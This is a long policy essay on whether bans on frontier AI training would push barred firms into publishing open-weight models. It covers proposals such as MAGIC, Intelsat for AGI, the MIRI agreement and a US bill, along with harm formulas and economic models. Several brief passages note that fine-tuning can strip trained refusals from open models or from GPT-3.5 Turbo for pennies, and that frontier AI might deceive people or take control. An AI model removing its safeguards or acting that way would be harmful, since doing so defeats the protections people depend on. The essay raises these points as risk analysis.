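# Whether barring firms from frontier AI training would push them into releasing open-weight models

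## What a ban on outside frontier training would forbid and allow

Frontier training means training AI models at or near the largest scale or highest capability of the day. Since 2023, researchers and politicians have proposed several ways to stop competing companies from doing it. Some proposals would allow it only in a joint project, a single development programme that several governments run or oversee. Others would stop it for everyone until it is safe. Both kinds would create barred firms, developers that still have staff and money but may no longer build the most capable models. What these firms could lawfully do instead depends on the details of each proposal, particularly whether its rules cover only making models or also giving away finished ones.

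### Models, weights and computation

A large AI model consists mainly of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A model can have anywhere from a few billion weights to trillions. Training sets their values. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text or other data, compares its predictions with the real continuation, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, uses the weights to compute an output but doesn't change them.

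Both activities use up computation, and the usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models, a common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per weight for every token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Training a model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for each token of training data, so a model with 70 billion weights and 2.4 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or about 10^24 FLOP. Running the same model takes roughly two operations per weight, or about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP, for each token. Training therefore ties up many chips for weeks or months, while use is split into small jobs that can run almost anywhere. An inspector is much more likely to notice training, which is a large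 part of why proposals for a ban tend to set a training limit, an amount of computation above which outsiders may not train a model.

Once a model is trained, its developer decides who gets the weights. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights. "Open source" usually requires more than open weights. For example, a draft AI statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball reserves the term for releases that include the code and training data as well as the weights, under a recognised open-source licence.

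An open release is permanent in practice. The developer can delete the file from its own page, but people who downloaded it keep their copies and can share them. They can run the model without sending requests to the developer, so the developer can't monitor their use or cut them off. They can also train the model further, at a small fraction of the original cost, to add skills or remove the refusals that the developer trained in.

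Some of a hosted model's capability also spreads to other developers, though more slowly. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The new model's training run may be small even if the original's was enormous, so a training limit that counts each run separately would catch only the original's.

### Where the limits lie

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the purest version of a monopoly, in which MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI able to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Member governments would require cloud-computing companies, which nearly all AI developers rely on, to block any training run above a set amount of computation. The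 paper suggests a limit of 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), based on the models of 2023. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. A footnote sketches a two-step version, in which developers would face reporting duties and audits above a lower "Frontier Threshold", and the law would prohibit training by default above a higher "Horizon Threshold". *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global cap on computation.

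A more recent design is less strict in its draft treaty than in its summary. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by the philosopher William MacAskill, is modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body that built the first global network of communications satellites. "Intelsat for AGI" would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52% of the votes. In the summary, members agree to ban all frontier training runs outside the project. In the draft treaty, they may train a model above 10^27 FLOP if the project approves and if they accept oversight to verify that the model does not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. MacAskill calls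 the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so the mismatch may just be loose drafting, but it matters to frontier companies because a licence would let them keep training frontier models outside the project.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), proposes a ban without a joint project. The ban is meant to delay superintelligence, potentially for decades, until someone knows how to build it safely. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid everyone from new training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

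To make these limits enforceable, Scher and colleagues would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) This cap fits the FLOP limits fairly well. At half its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs around 10^15 operations a second, so an unmonitored set of 16 would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24.

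The distance between 10^24 and 10^27 is a factor of a thousand, and two open-weight models from 2025 give a sense of what lies in between. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Both are slightly too large for MAGIC's suggested limit and for the Scher agreement. Under the Intelsat draft they fall short of the limit by a factor of 200 or more, and a barred firm could train models like them, and much larger ones, without asking anybody. (How capable a model under either limit could become is a separate matter, since methods keep improving.)

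### What remains for a firm outside

Under MAGIC, an outside company could keep building narrow AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the moratorium not to affect most current AI development. In some versions, the consortium would also run a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that outsiders could use remotely under supervision. However, the proposal includes no contract or stake for existing AI companies, and the benefits would be shared among member countries. The paper discusses staff mainly as potential recruits. MAGIC would attract top researchers with its resources and reputation, and non-compete clauses would keep them from taking up similar projects after they leave. Those clauses would not bind the researchers who remain at barred firms, because MAGIC would never have hired them.

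MacAskill's plan gives companies a much larger role. The project would contract its development work out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Firms that win no contract could buy in, as the plan sets aside 23% of the equity for later members, including companies and individuals. Company shareholders would get a portion of the profits but no vote. That investment might compensate a company's owners, but it would do less for a research team that wanted to work at the frontier. The team would remain free to train anything below 10^27 FLOP.

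A firm's options under this plan also depend on which country it is in. A country outside the project stays "in good standing" if it verifiably trains nothing above the limit without permission and launches no cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It then receives, among other things, a share of the profits and the right to buy hosted access to models that the project has opened up. Only the list of benefits for members includes the ability to buy frontier chips (the H100 or better). A firm in a non-member country could therefore run short of hardware well before it reached the training limit.

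The Scher agreement would bar everyone from frontier training, so no company would get a contract to do it. The agreement is meant to preserve access to current AI applications, and inspectors would check whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Developers could keep selling hosted access to their existing models and, with approval, train new ones using up to 10^24 FLOP, though the agreement would also restrict some research into better algorithms.

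### Rules on publishing weights

The proposals say little about publishing models. MAGIC comes closest to a general rule in its summary, which includes the phrase "nonproliferation of AI models everywhere else" alongside the consortium's monopoly. Read strictly, that could rule out open releases by anyone, but the paper never turns the phrase into a provision. Its moratorium applies to the size of training runs, and its secrecy measures (isolated networks, background checks, vetting of research before anyone shares it) protect the consortium's own work. Its conclusion also points away from a ban on open releases. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge misuse risks from models below the limit but consider such models "largely controllable through human oversight and evaluation", reasoning that they take supervised rather than autonomous actions. That may be true of hosted models, but it is hard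 to see how it holds for downloaded ones, which only the user can supervise, since the user may be the one misusing them.

Under the Intelsat draft, releasing the weights of the project's own models counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds of the votes and, in the summary's version, the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The treaty's definition of a "secure" model also requires that nobody could realistically alter it into an unsafe one, and a strong open-weight model would have trouble meeting that standard. Neither provision applies to outsiders. The draft doesn't restrict what a company may do with the weights of a model it trained itself below 10^27 FLOP, so the treaty would not stop the company from publishing them.

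Scher and colleagues list the agreement's main components as a governance structure, chip controls, research restrictions, and "nonproliferation and enforcement". Nonproliferation here means export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them, and none of the listed components directly limits publishing weights. The approval requirement could limit it indirectly. An authority that must approve every run above 10^22 FLOP could ask what the developer plans to do with the model and approve the run only if the weights stay closed. The cap of 16 chips would do less to limit the use of published weights. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so a small group could run a downloaded model of that size with far fewer than 16 chips, although it could not serve the model to millions of people.

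### A domestic bill with a different trigger

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that has been before the United States Congress since September 2026 and is not law, would restrict AI systems based on capability rather than computation. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), firms would submit plans to the department before development and would need its final approval before public deployment. Individuals who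 break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The bill would not create a joint project, but it would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The bill's broadest provision covers "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in the libertarian magazine, reports that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six listed traits. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call, others include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release says today's models can automate research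 "to build smarter AI", and concludes that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. That conclusion would be hard to avoid if regulators accepted the press release's description of today's models.

The sponsors' summary does not mention open models, but two features of the bill would affect them more than anything in the Intelsat treaty or the MAGIC paper. The bill's ban on possession would seem to cover anyone who downloads a forbidden model as well as the company that posted it. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the relevant capabilities, and open weights make a model easy to modify. A smaller open model with none of the listed traits would not be banned, but it might still need approval if the new department classed it as advanced.

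In September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Reason reports that by November, Casar was calling a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) a priority for the next Congress.

A firm barred from frontier training by rules like these would still have engineers, money and some legal room to train smaller models, and it could try to win users and influence by publishing those models' weights. This would be displacement, where blocking an activity causes it to reappear in another form. The worry is that enough firms would release weights to raise the risk of misuse while the risk from frontier systems falls.

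## The displacement argument and how to measure it

A training ban would raise misuse in this way only if five things were true:

1. The ban frees staff, money and chips that firms would have used for frontier training.
2. Much of this stays in general model development, instead of going to narrow products or leaving AI altogether.
3. Barred firms publish weights more often than they would have without the ban.
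4. The models they publish are capable enough to matter to someone planning serious harm.
5. The misuse these models add outweighs any misuse that the ban prevents.

The argument needs all five, but how much of it survives depends on which one is false.

If the joint project takes over the staff and chips, barred firms will have little left to redirect into open-weight models. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, sketches one way this could happen, in which a single favoured company buys its competitors and merges them into its own effort, helped by cheap capital and a government that waives antitrust enforcement. Forethought's Intelsat plan raises the possibility of guaranteeing that sufficiently advanced chips go only to the project. The project could also conceivably hire a large share of the relevant researchers, since Scher and colleagues think that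 only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research towards superintelligence.

Researchers freed by the ban might also move to medical imaging or self-driving cars, so the ban could free many of them without producing more general-purpose models. The Scher agreement would encourage this shift by exempting AI for specific applications and having inspectors check that permitted medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. A barred team could still train a general model under those rules, but it couldn't test new methods on it.

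If barred firms instead build smaller general models but keep the weights private, the result is more hosted access, which developers can still supervise. The law could force this outcome. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) critiques "Plan A", an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development. According to the critique, Plan A would ban any further advanced open-weight models, which would stop displacement into open-weight releases if governments could enforce it. One of the plan's authors replied that Plan A would still work without the ban, so the displacement objection applies only to the version without it.

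If firms release models that are too weak to help with serious harm, the ban mainly gives the public more free software. If the models are harmful but the ban prevents even more misuse elsewhere, displacement does damage, but overall misuse doesn't rise as the objection claims. A ban could prevent misuse by reducing spillover, which is the capability that open models gain from frontier work through distillation, published methods or staff who change jobs. Open models should improve more slowly if they can no longer learn from new frontier work.

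### What counts as displacement

People use the word "displacement" loosely. In drug policy, for example, the "balloon effect" includes crops that move from one region to another. A stricter definition helps when analyzing a training ban, because different responses to the ban need different remedies.

In displacement in the strict sense, a barred firm lawfully trains a smaller model and publishes it because it is no longer allowed to train a frontier one. No government has yet imposed a frontier training ban, so there is no direct example. The closest is probably DeepSeek's open-weight R1, which the company released in January 2025 while under US chip controls, but it counts only if the controls contributed to the decision to publish.

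Relocation means moving the forbidden activity to a country outside the agreement. Chinese labs have done something similar by using data centres outside China to access Nvidia chips they could not import. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) quotes earlier work that lists cloud computing among the usual ways around chip controls. The remedy is to bring more countries into the agreement or extend the controls abroad.

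Evasion means secretly continuing the forbidden activity inside the agreement's territory. Gomes gives an example, again from chip controls. By December 2025, the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. Better inspection and heavier penalties might reduce such smuggling, but they would not stop a barred firm from publishing a model it was allowed to train.

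Some releases that follow a ban would have happened without it. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, when no law stopped it from training at the frontier. The model was also strong for its time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting. If a training ban had begun a month before the release, gpt-oss would have looked like a clear case of displacement.

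Counting open releases after a ban would therefore overstate the ban's effect. A better method is to compare barred firms with similar developers that never trained near the limit. Suppose barred firms go from two open releases a year to six, while the comparison group goes from four to seven. This suggests that three of the barred firms' four additional releases reflect a general trend and one is due to the ban. The method is imperfect because developers in the comparison group might change their own plans once their strongest rivals can no longer train frontier models.

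### Published versions of the argument

Warnings about how developers would respond to a ban are common, but most concern relocation or evasion, and some come from people who want a ban. *Mitigating pause failures*, a guide from PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, concedes that development above the permitted threshold might continue in secret. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, ControlAI, which wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, rejects a ban on new US data centres, partly because companies could still build dangerous systems elsewhere.

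Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, comes closer to a claim about displacement. Belrose assumes that a realistic pause would cover only some countries, and predicts that illegal labs would operate inside those countries while using training hardware abroad. The least safety-conscious researchers would join labs based in countries without a pause, perhaps working remotely. Legal labs would exploit loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, for instance by building models that have fewer parameters than GPT-4 but use them more efficiently. This last prediction covers the first two premises of the displacement argument fairly well, but does not include publishing the weights.

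A forum post from August 2026, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, adds a possible economic mechanism by reproducing a conversation with antra, a contributor at Anima Labs who opposes a pause. Antra thinks research on better architectures and training methods currently needs little computation or investment, but hardly anyone outside the leading labs does it commercially because investors expect the frontier labs to succeed first. If so, a ban could attract new investment into smaller models as well as redirect the barred firms' own money. Antra, though, concludes that the threat of regulation would lead to evasion, with chips scattered across grey and black markets. The post's author also expects small AI companies to flourish under a pause, but welcomes the prospect because they might build more specialised and personal systems.

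None of these predictions covers every step from a training ban to more published weights to more misuse. Belrose and antra make the early steps plausible but offer no data for them, and the later steps need separate evidence.

### Gomes on restricted access

The closest thing to a full displacement argument in print is Gomes's paper from April 2026. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access to open-weight models may move risk around without reducing it. The paper compares three policy regimes:

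- **Restriction without governed alternatives.** Users who can't get models through official channels turn to unauthorised tools, offshore providers and illicit supply chains. Authorities then see less of what people do with AI.
- **Restriction with governed alternatives.** Governments pair the restriction with monitored cloud services and subsidised access. More users stay where auditors can see them, although people who specifically want to avoid oversight still leave.
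- **Openness with hardware-layer governance.** Developers may distribute weights widely, while security features in the chips check whether users comply with the rules when they train or run models. This is the regime Gomes prefers.

Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may cancel the gain if people have no governed alternative.

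Under the stricter definitions above, most of the paper's evidence is not about displacement. Smuggling chips and using forbidden tools at work are both evasion. In a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Users who switch to providers abroad are relocating. Gomes also points to the growth of the open-model platform Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, though that growth could easily have happened without any restriction. The figures make it plausible that people work around controls, but they don't show how much activity a restriction moved or whether total harm rose.

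A more basic difference is that Gomes is concerned with restrictions on who may obtain models, whereas a training ban restricts who may make them. Gomes mainly expects users to look for another source of models, while the displacement argument is about developers looking for another product. Access controls could make open weights harder to get, even if a training ban made them more plentiful. Gomes would presumably welcome part of that increase, since the paper treats open weights as one of the main ways for countries without large data centres to build their own AI capacity. The paper's evidence can't show what share of a barred lab's effort would go into open releases.

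### A simple account of the net effect

That share is the displacement rate, and it is one of four quantities in a rough formula for the net effect:

change in misuse harm = d × E × m − S

Here E is the barred effort, the frontier work that the ban actually stops. The displacement rate, d, is the extra open-weight effort the ban causes, as a share of E. Each unit of displaced effort adds harm m, and the ban avoids harm S by reducing spillover. The first premise is about the size of E, the second and third are about d, and the fourth is about m. The fifth is true if the whole expression is greater than zero.

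Take some invented numbers, chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. A ban stops $100 billion a year of frontier work, so E is 100 if one unit is a billion dollars. Each displaced billion adds 2 points of expected harm, and reduced spillover avoids 20 points. (A point could be a certain number of deaths or a certain amount of damage, provided it means the same thing throughout.) Barred firms keep 30% of the stopped effort in general model development and put 40% of that into open-weight models. This gives d = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the change in misuse harm is

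0.12 × 100 × 2 − 20 = +4

so misuse gets worse by 4 points. But suppose it turns out that 5% of the barred effort would have gone into open-weight models even without a ban. Only the remaining 7% is extra, d falls to 0.07, and the sum becomes

0.07 × 100 × 2 − 20 = −6

Now misuse falls by 6 points. Firms spend the same amount on open models after the ban in both cases. The result reverses only because the estimate of what they would have done without the ban is different.

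The break-even rate, at which the ban leaves misuse unchanged, follows from setting the expression to zero. Then d × E × m = S, and

break-even d = S ÷ (E × m)

With the numbers above, the break-even rate is 20 ÷ (100 × 2) = 0.10. Misuse rises if more than a tenth of the barred effort reappears as extra open-weight work, and falls if less does. A larger barred effort lowers the break-even rate. If the joint project absorbed enough firms to cut E from 100 to 40 while S stayed the same, the rate would rise to 0.25, so misuse would increase only if more than a quarter of the barred effort reappeared as extra open-weight work.

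If there is no spillover to lose, S is zero and any positive d increases misuse, as long as the displaced models do net harm. At the other extreme, if S is larger than E × m, the break-even rate is above 1. Barred firms could then put all of their former frontier effort into open models without raising misuse overall. (A rate above 1 is possible in principle, because d also counts new developers who enter the market in response to the ban, as antra's account implies they might.)

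The formula also leaves out timing. Barred firms might publish models within months, whereas spillover could take years to shrink, since open developers could still learn from existing frontier models. Suppose d stays at 0.07 but S is only 5 points in the first year and 30 in the fifth. Misuse would rise by 9 points in the first year and fall by 16 in the fifth. Someone who judged the ban after a year would wrongly conclude that it increases misuse in the longer run.

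m is perhaps the easiest of the four quantities to misread. It should measure marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a broad consensus that this is the right standard for judging openness. The comparison matters because other models can also be misused. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model, with as few as ten training examples and for less than $0.20. Open models available in August 2025 from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also scored about as well as gpt-oss-120B on the same biology test. Another model at that level would have added less risk than the first did. The formula gives every displaced billion the same m, so it would tend to exaggerate the harm from many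 similar releases.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computation and expertise, which concentrates the misuse risk among well-resourced actors. A training limit might lead barred firms to publish smaller models instead. These would probably be less capable, but more people could run and alter them, so it isn't obvious whether m would rise or fall.

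The benefits of defensive uses also have to be subtracted from m. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that defenders need comparable open models, and note that federal agencies already rely on open-source software for work including cybersecurity. The companies have a commercial interest in this conclusion, but defensive benefits still belong in the calculation. If open models helped defenders more than attackers, m would be negative, and extra releases would reduce harm.

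### Frontier risk in the balance

Even a well-measured rise in misuse would not settle whether the ban is a mistake, because reducing misuse is not its main purpose. A fuller sum subtracts F, the expected harm from frontier systems that the ban avoids:

change in total harm = d × E × m − S − F

In the example where misuse rises by 4 points, the ban still lowers total harm if F is greater than 4. (A complete assessment would also count the benefits of AI that the ban delays, and the risk that governments abuse their new powers.)

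Scher and colleagues would put F very high. They think humanity could probably survive even catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, but might not survive AI systems capable of permanently taking control. On that view, some extra misuse is acceptable in exchange for a ban that works. Someone who thinks these frontier systems pose little danger would put F near zero, and might reject the same ban because of those 4 points.

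F could also be negative. Belrose argues that a pause would make frontier AI more dangerous, because safety researchers would have to test their ideas on older, weaker models while hardware kept improving. Belrose assumes that chip performance for a given price doubles every two and a half years, so hardware would become 16 times as cost-effective during a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could make a sudden leap in capability with little time to find and correct problems. If Belrose is right, a ban could do more harm than good even with no displacement.

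## Why a barred firm might or might not publish its models

A company barred from training frontier models still has to find a use for its staff, money and chips. Publishing weights is one of at least seven options, and it often earns nothing directly. Whether premises 2 and 3 hold therefore depends on how profitable the alternatives are and who would fund a model that the company gives away.

### What else the firm could do

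| Option | Where the income comes from | Who might finance it |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the joint project under contract | Development fees, perhaps a share of profits | Member governments and the project's investors |
| Sell computing capacity | Rent on chips and data centres | Lenders, cloud companies, the project as a tenant |
| Build applications on hosted models | Subscriptions, minus the fee for the model | Customers and venture capital |
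| Train smaller closed models | Subscriptions and API fees | Investors who see a niche that the project neglects |
| Train smaller open models | Hosting, licences, or sales of some other product | Sellers of chips, cloud services or advertising |
| Relocate | Frontier products, if another country allows them | Governments and investors outside the agreement |
| Shut down | Sale of chips and other assets | Nobody |

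A firm can combine several of these, and its chips and staff may end up in different places. The very large training runs in MacAskill's Intelsat plan would need a lot of data centres, many of them owned by the barred firms. A firm that leased its chips to the project would have a steady income but less hardware for its own models. The Scher agreement doesn't include a project that would lease the firms' chips.

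A firm that already has many users may find it easiest to switch to building applications. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) give two examples of companies that already do this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. The coding tool Cursor combines models from several developers, and Notion built a feature for outside agents on Anthropic's Claude. A barred firm could replace its own model with the project's and keep its customers, provided the project sold hosted access on acceptable terms. If most firms did this, they would no longer need big training teams, and premise 2 would largely fail.

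A smaller closed model costs as much to train as a smaller open one. It has to compete with whatever the project sells, but it could still win customers on price, speed or privacy. The companies with the most to lose would probably try this before releasing open-weight models. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings by July 2026, at valuations approaching $1 trillion that depended on closed frontier models and expensive API access. Shareholders who bought shares on that basis would presumably want a contract with the project or another paid product.

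### Commercial reasons to publish weights

Some companies publish weights because free models increase demand for something else they sell, which economists call a complement. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips when more people run open models. 吕 applies similar reasoning to Microsoft, which holds a large stake in OpenAI but also rents out computing power to users of open models, and to venture capital firms, whose start-ups mostly can't afford to train a large model. A training ban would leave this motive mostly intact, and might even strengthen it for Nvidia, which would otherwise depend heavily on one very large customer.

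Other developers, such as Alibaba with its Qwen models, publish weights and charge for running the model. But anyone else with enough chips can offer the same service. When Meta published a large model in October 2026, at least seven other companies offered it through their own platforms on the first day. A licence can recover some of the lost income by requiring big commercial users to pay, but a barred firm would also have to compete with the project's hosted models, which would be better.

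Free weights also attract developers. Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face's August 2026 count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. Some of those developers may later pay the same company for a stronger model, but a barred firm would have no frontier model to sell them. However, customers who dislike depending on a single government-run supplier might place more value on weights that nobody can take away.

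Weakening a stronger rival is the motive that a monopoly would change most. 吕 argues that Meta gave away its Llama models to reduce the premium that closed competitors could charge. This can hurt a rival that depends on subscriptions, but a government-funded project could lose customers and keep training. The Intelsat project would fall in between, since it would have shareholders and distribute profits. A barred firm that had bought shares in it would reduce its own dividends by undercutting it. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) links the openness of leading AI firms to intense competition for global technological leadership. Firms inside the agreement would have less reason to compete for leadership once the law had settled who leads, although Chinese firms outside it might have motives of their own.

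The signatures on the July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights fit this account fairly well. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, lists Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz among the first 25 signatories, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. However, signing a letter requires little of a firm. OpenAI had signed by 2 August, when the letter had 235 signatories (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), but its signature did not commit it to publishing anything.

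### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

In a model they revised in November 2026, Xu and colleagues treat openness as part of a pricing decision. An incumbent developer owns an AI model. A deployer, such as the maker of a coding assistant, adapts it into a product, and people use the product more if it is better adapted. In the second of two periods, an entrant offers a rival AI model. Openness is a scale that covers documentation, tools and licence terms as well as weights.

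In the first period, the incumbent chooses a fee w₁, which can be high or low, and a level of openness η₁. The deployer then chooses how much effort Q₁ to put into adaptation. It earns θ for each unit of use, pays the fee out of that, and spends cQ₁² ÷ (1 + η₁) on adaptation, where c sets the general level of costs. Its best choice is

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) ÷ 2c

so a lower fee and greater openness both lead to more effort and more use.

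In the second period, the deployer can stay or switch. Experience with the incumbent's model divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ₁, where k measures how much the deployer learns from use. But the tools and information that the incumbent published also help with the rival's model, and divide the cost of switching by 1 + η₁. With the other terms equal, the deployer stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁

Openness therefore helps the incumbent now and its competitor later. Xu and colleagues show that the incumbent needs to consider only three strategies:

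- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, open the model fully and accept that the deployer will leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee and restrict openness just enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model more and learns more about it. The incumbent can then be more open than under Defend without losing the deployer.

One of the paper's illustrations sets θ at 5, c at 1, the two fees at 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness at 1.5. Putting these numbers into the formulas gives the following profits for the incumbent over both periods:

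| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer costs the incumbent more than it is worth, so the incumbent takes its profits now instead. At k = 0.20 it tries to keep the deployer, and openness drops by more than three-quarters. At k = 0.25 the incumbent recovers the cost of charging a low fee, and openness rises again.

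The implication for a barred firm depends on who the entrant is. If the entrant is another barred firm, Xu and colleagues' model fits quite well, because they assume that rival AI models are about equally capable, and a training limit would bring outside developers closer together in capability. Firms whose customers had learned a lot about their AI models would then choose partial openness, which might not include publishing the weights.

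The assumption of equal capability fails if the entrant is the joint project. As a rough extension, suppose the project's better model divides the deployer's adaptation cost by a further factor g. The deployer then stays with the barred firm only if 1 + kQ₁ ≥ g(1 + η₁). With k at 0.25, the barred firm has the best chance of keeping the deployer if it charges the low fee and publishes nothing. Q₁ is then 2.25, and the left side is about 1.56. A project whose model cut adaptation costs by more than 36% would therefore win the deployer whatever the barred firm did. The barred firm's best remaining strategy would be Harvest, which means full openness.

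This is probably the best theoretical support for premise 3, but it has two weak points. Harvest is profitable because the incumbent still collects a high fee for a model it has fully opened, and competing hosts would tend to push that fee down. The theory also assumes the incumbent already has its product and leaves out the cost of training it. A barred firm might well publish its existing models to earn a last round of income, but it wouldn't necessarily pay to train a successor. That would produce a burst of releases soon after a ban and fewer later.

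A company that uses its own model in its own products has different incentives. In one version of Xu and colleagues' analysis, the incumbent and the deployer are a single firm that must use its own model. That firm chooses full openness because it has no outside customer to lose. This version fits a company like Meta better than a lab that depends on API fees.

### Growth against immediate revenue

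In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) instead describes a firm that looks at the best existing open model and then decides whether to build a new one. If it builds one, it can either license the new model to other companies for immediate revenue or publish it permanently, let outsiders improve it, and use the improved version in its own applications.

Small firms have few applications to improve, so they prefer to charge licence fees. A firm that owned most of the applications would have so many resources that outside help would hardly matter. Firms in between gain most from publishing, so larger firms are more likely to publish up to a certain size and less likely beyond it. Habibi thinks that even the biggest technology companies own only a modest share of the possible uses of language models, which would explain why some of them give models away.

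Habibi also compared actual releases and found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a model for each additional 10 points by which it led the best open model on a 100-point benchmark. For-profit organisations were 14–18% less likely to publish than others, though big technology companies were 20% more likely to publish than other for-profit firms.

In this account, a ban would favour publishing in two ways. The project's hosted models would take customers from a barred firm, so the firm would give up less revenue by releasing its weights. A common limit would also shrink any outside firm's lead over the best open model. This second effect may be small, because the lead was already small in 2026. 吕 reports that the average performance gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones had narrowed to 3.3% by July that year. If that equals 3.3 points on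 Habibi's scale, removing the gap would raise the chance of publication by only about 3.5 percentage points. This estimate is very rough, because it treats a correlation among older models as causal and because an average can hide a larger lead for the best flagship model.

Habibi also finds that when good open models already exist, only larger firms find it profitable to develop new ones, which tends to reduce displacement. A ban could therefore lead developers to publish a larger share of their new models but train fewer of them, and the displacement rate depends on both.

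In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) also find that a developer generally keeps a model closed if the model performs well enough to sell without further work by others. In their analysis, the developer weighs licence revenue against the reputation it gains from openness. It releases weaker models more openly, which matches Google's practice of publishing less capable models alongside its closed flagships.

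Qiu and colleagues also add a regulator that imposes a cost on closed models but exempts open ones. The EU's AI Act does something like this by exempting open-source models from some documentation duties. Constantin (2026) writes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models. A ban that confined barred firms to smaller models would tend to keep them eligible for the exemption, so European law would contribute to any shift toward open-weight releases.

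### A legal ceiling

A training ban would limit how far a barred firm could improve its models, and none of these papers includes such a legal limit. Xu and colleagues hold capability fixed for everyone, Qiu and colleagues take a model's initial performance as given, and Habibi lets quality grow with outside contributions.

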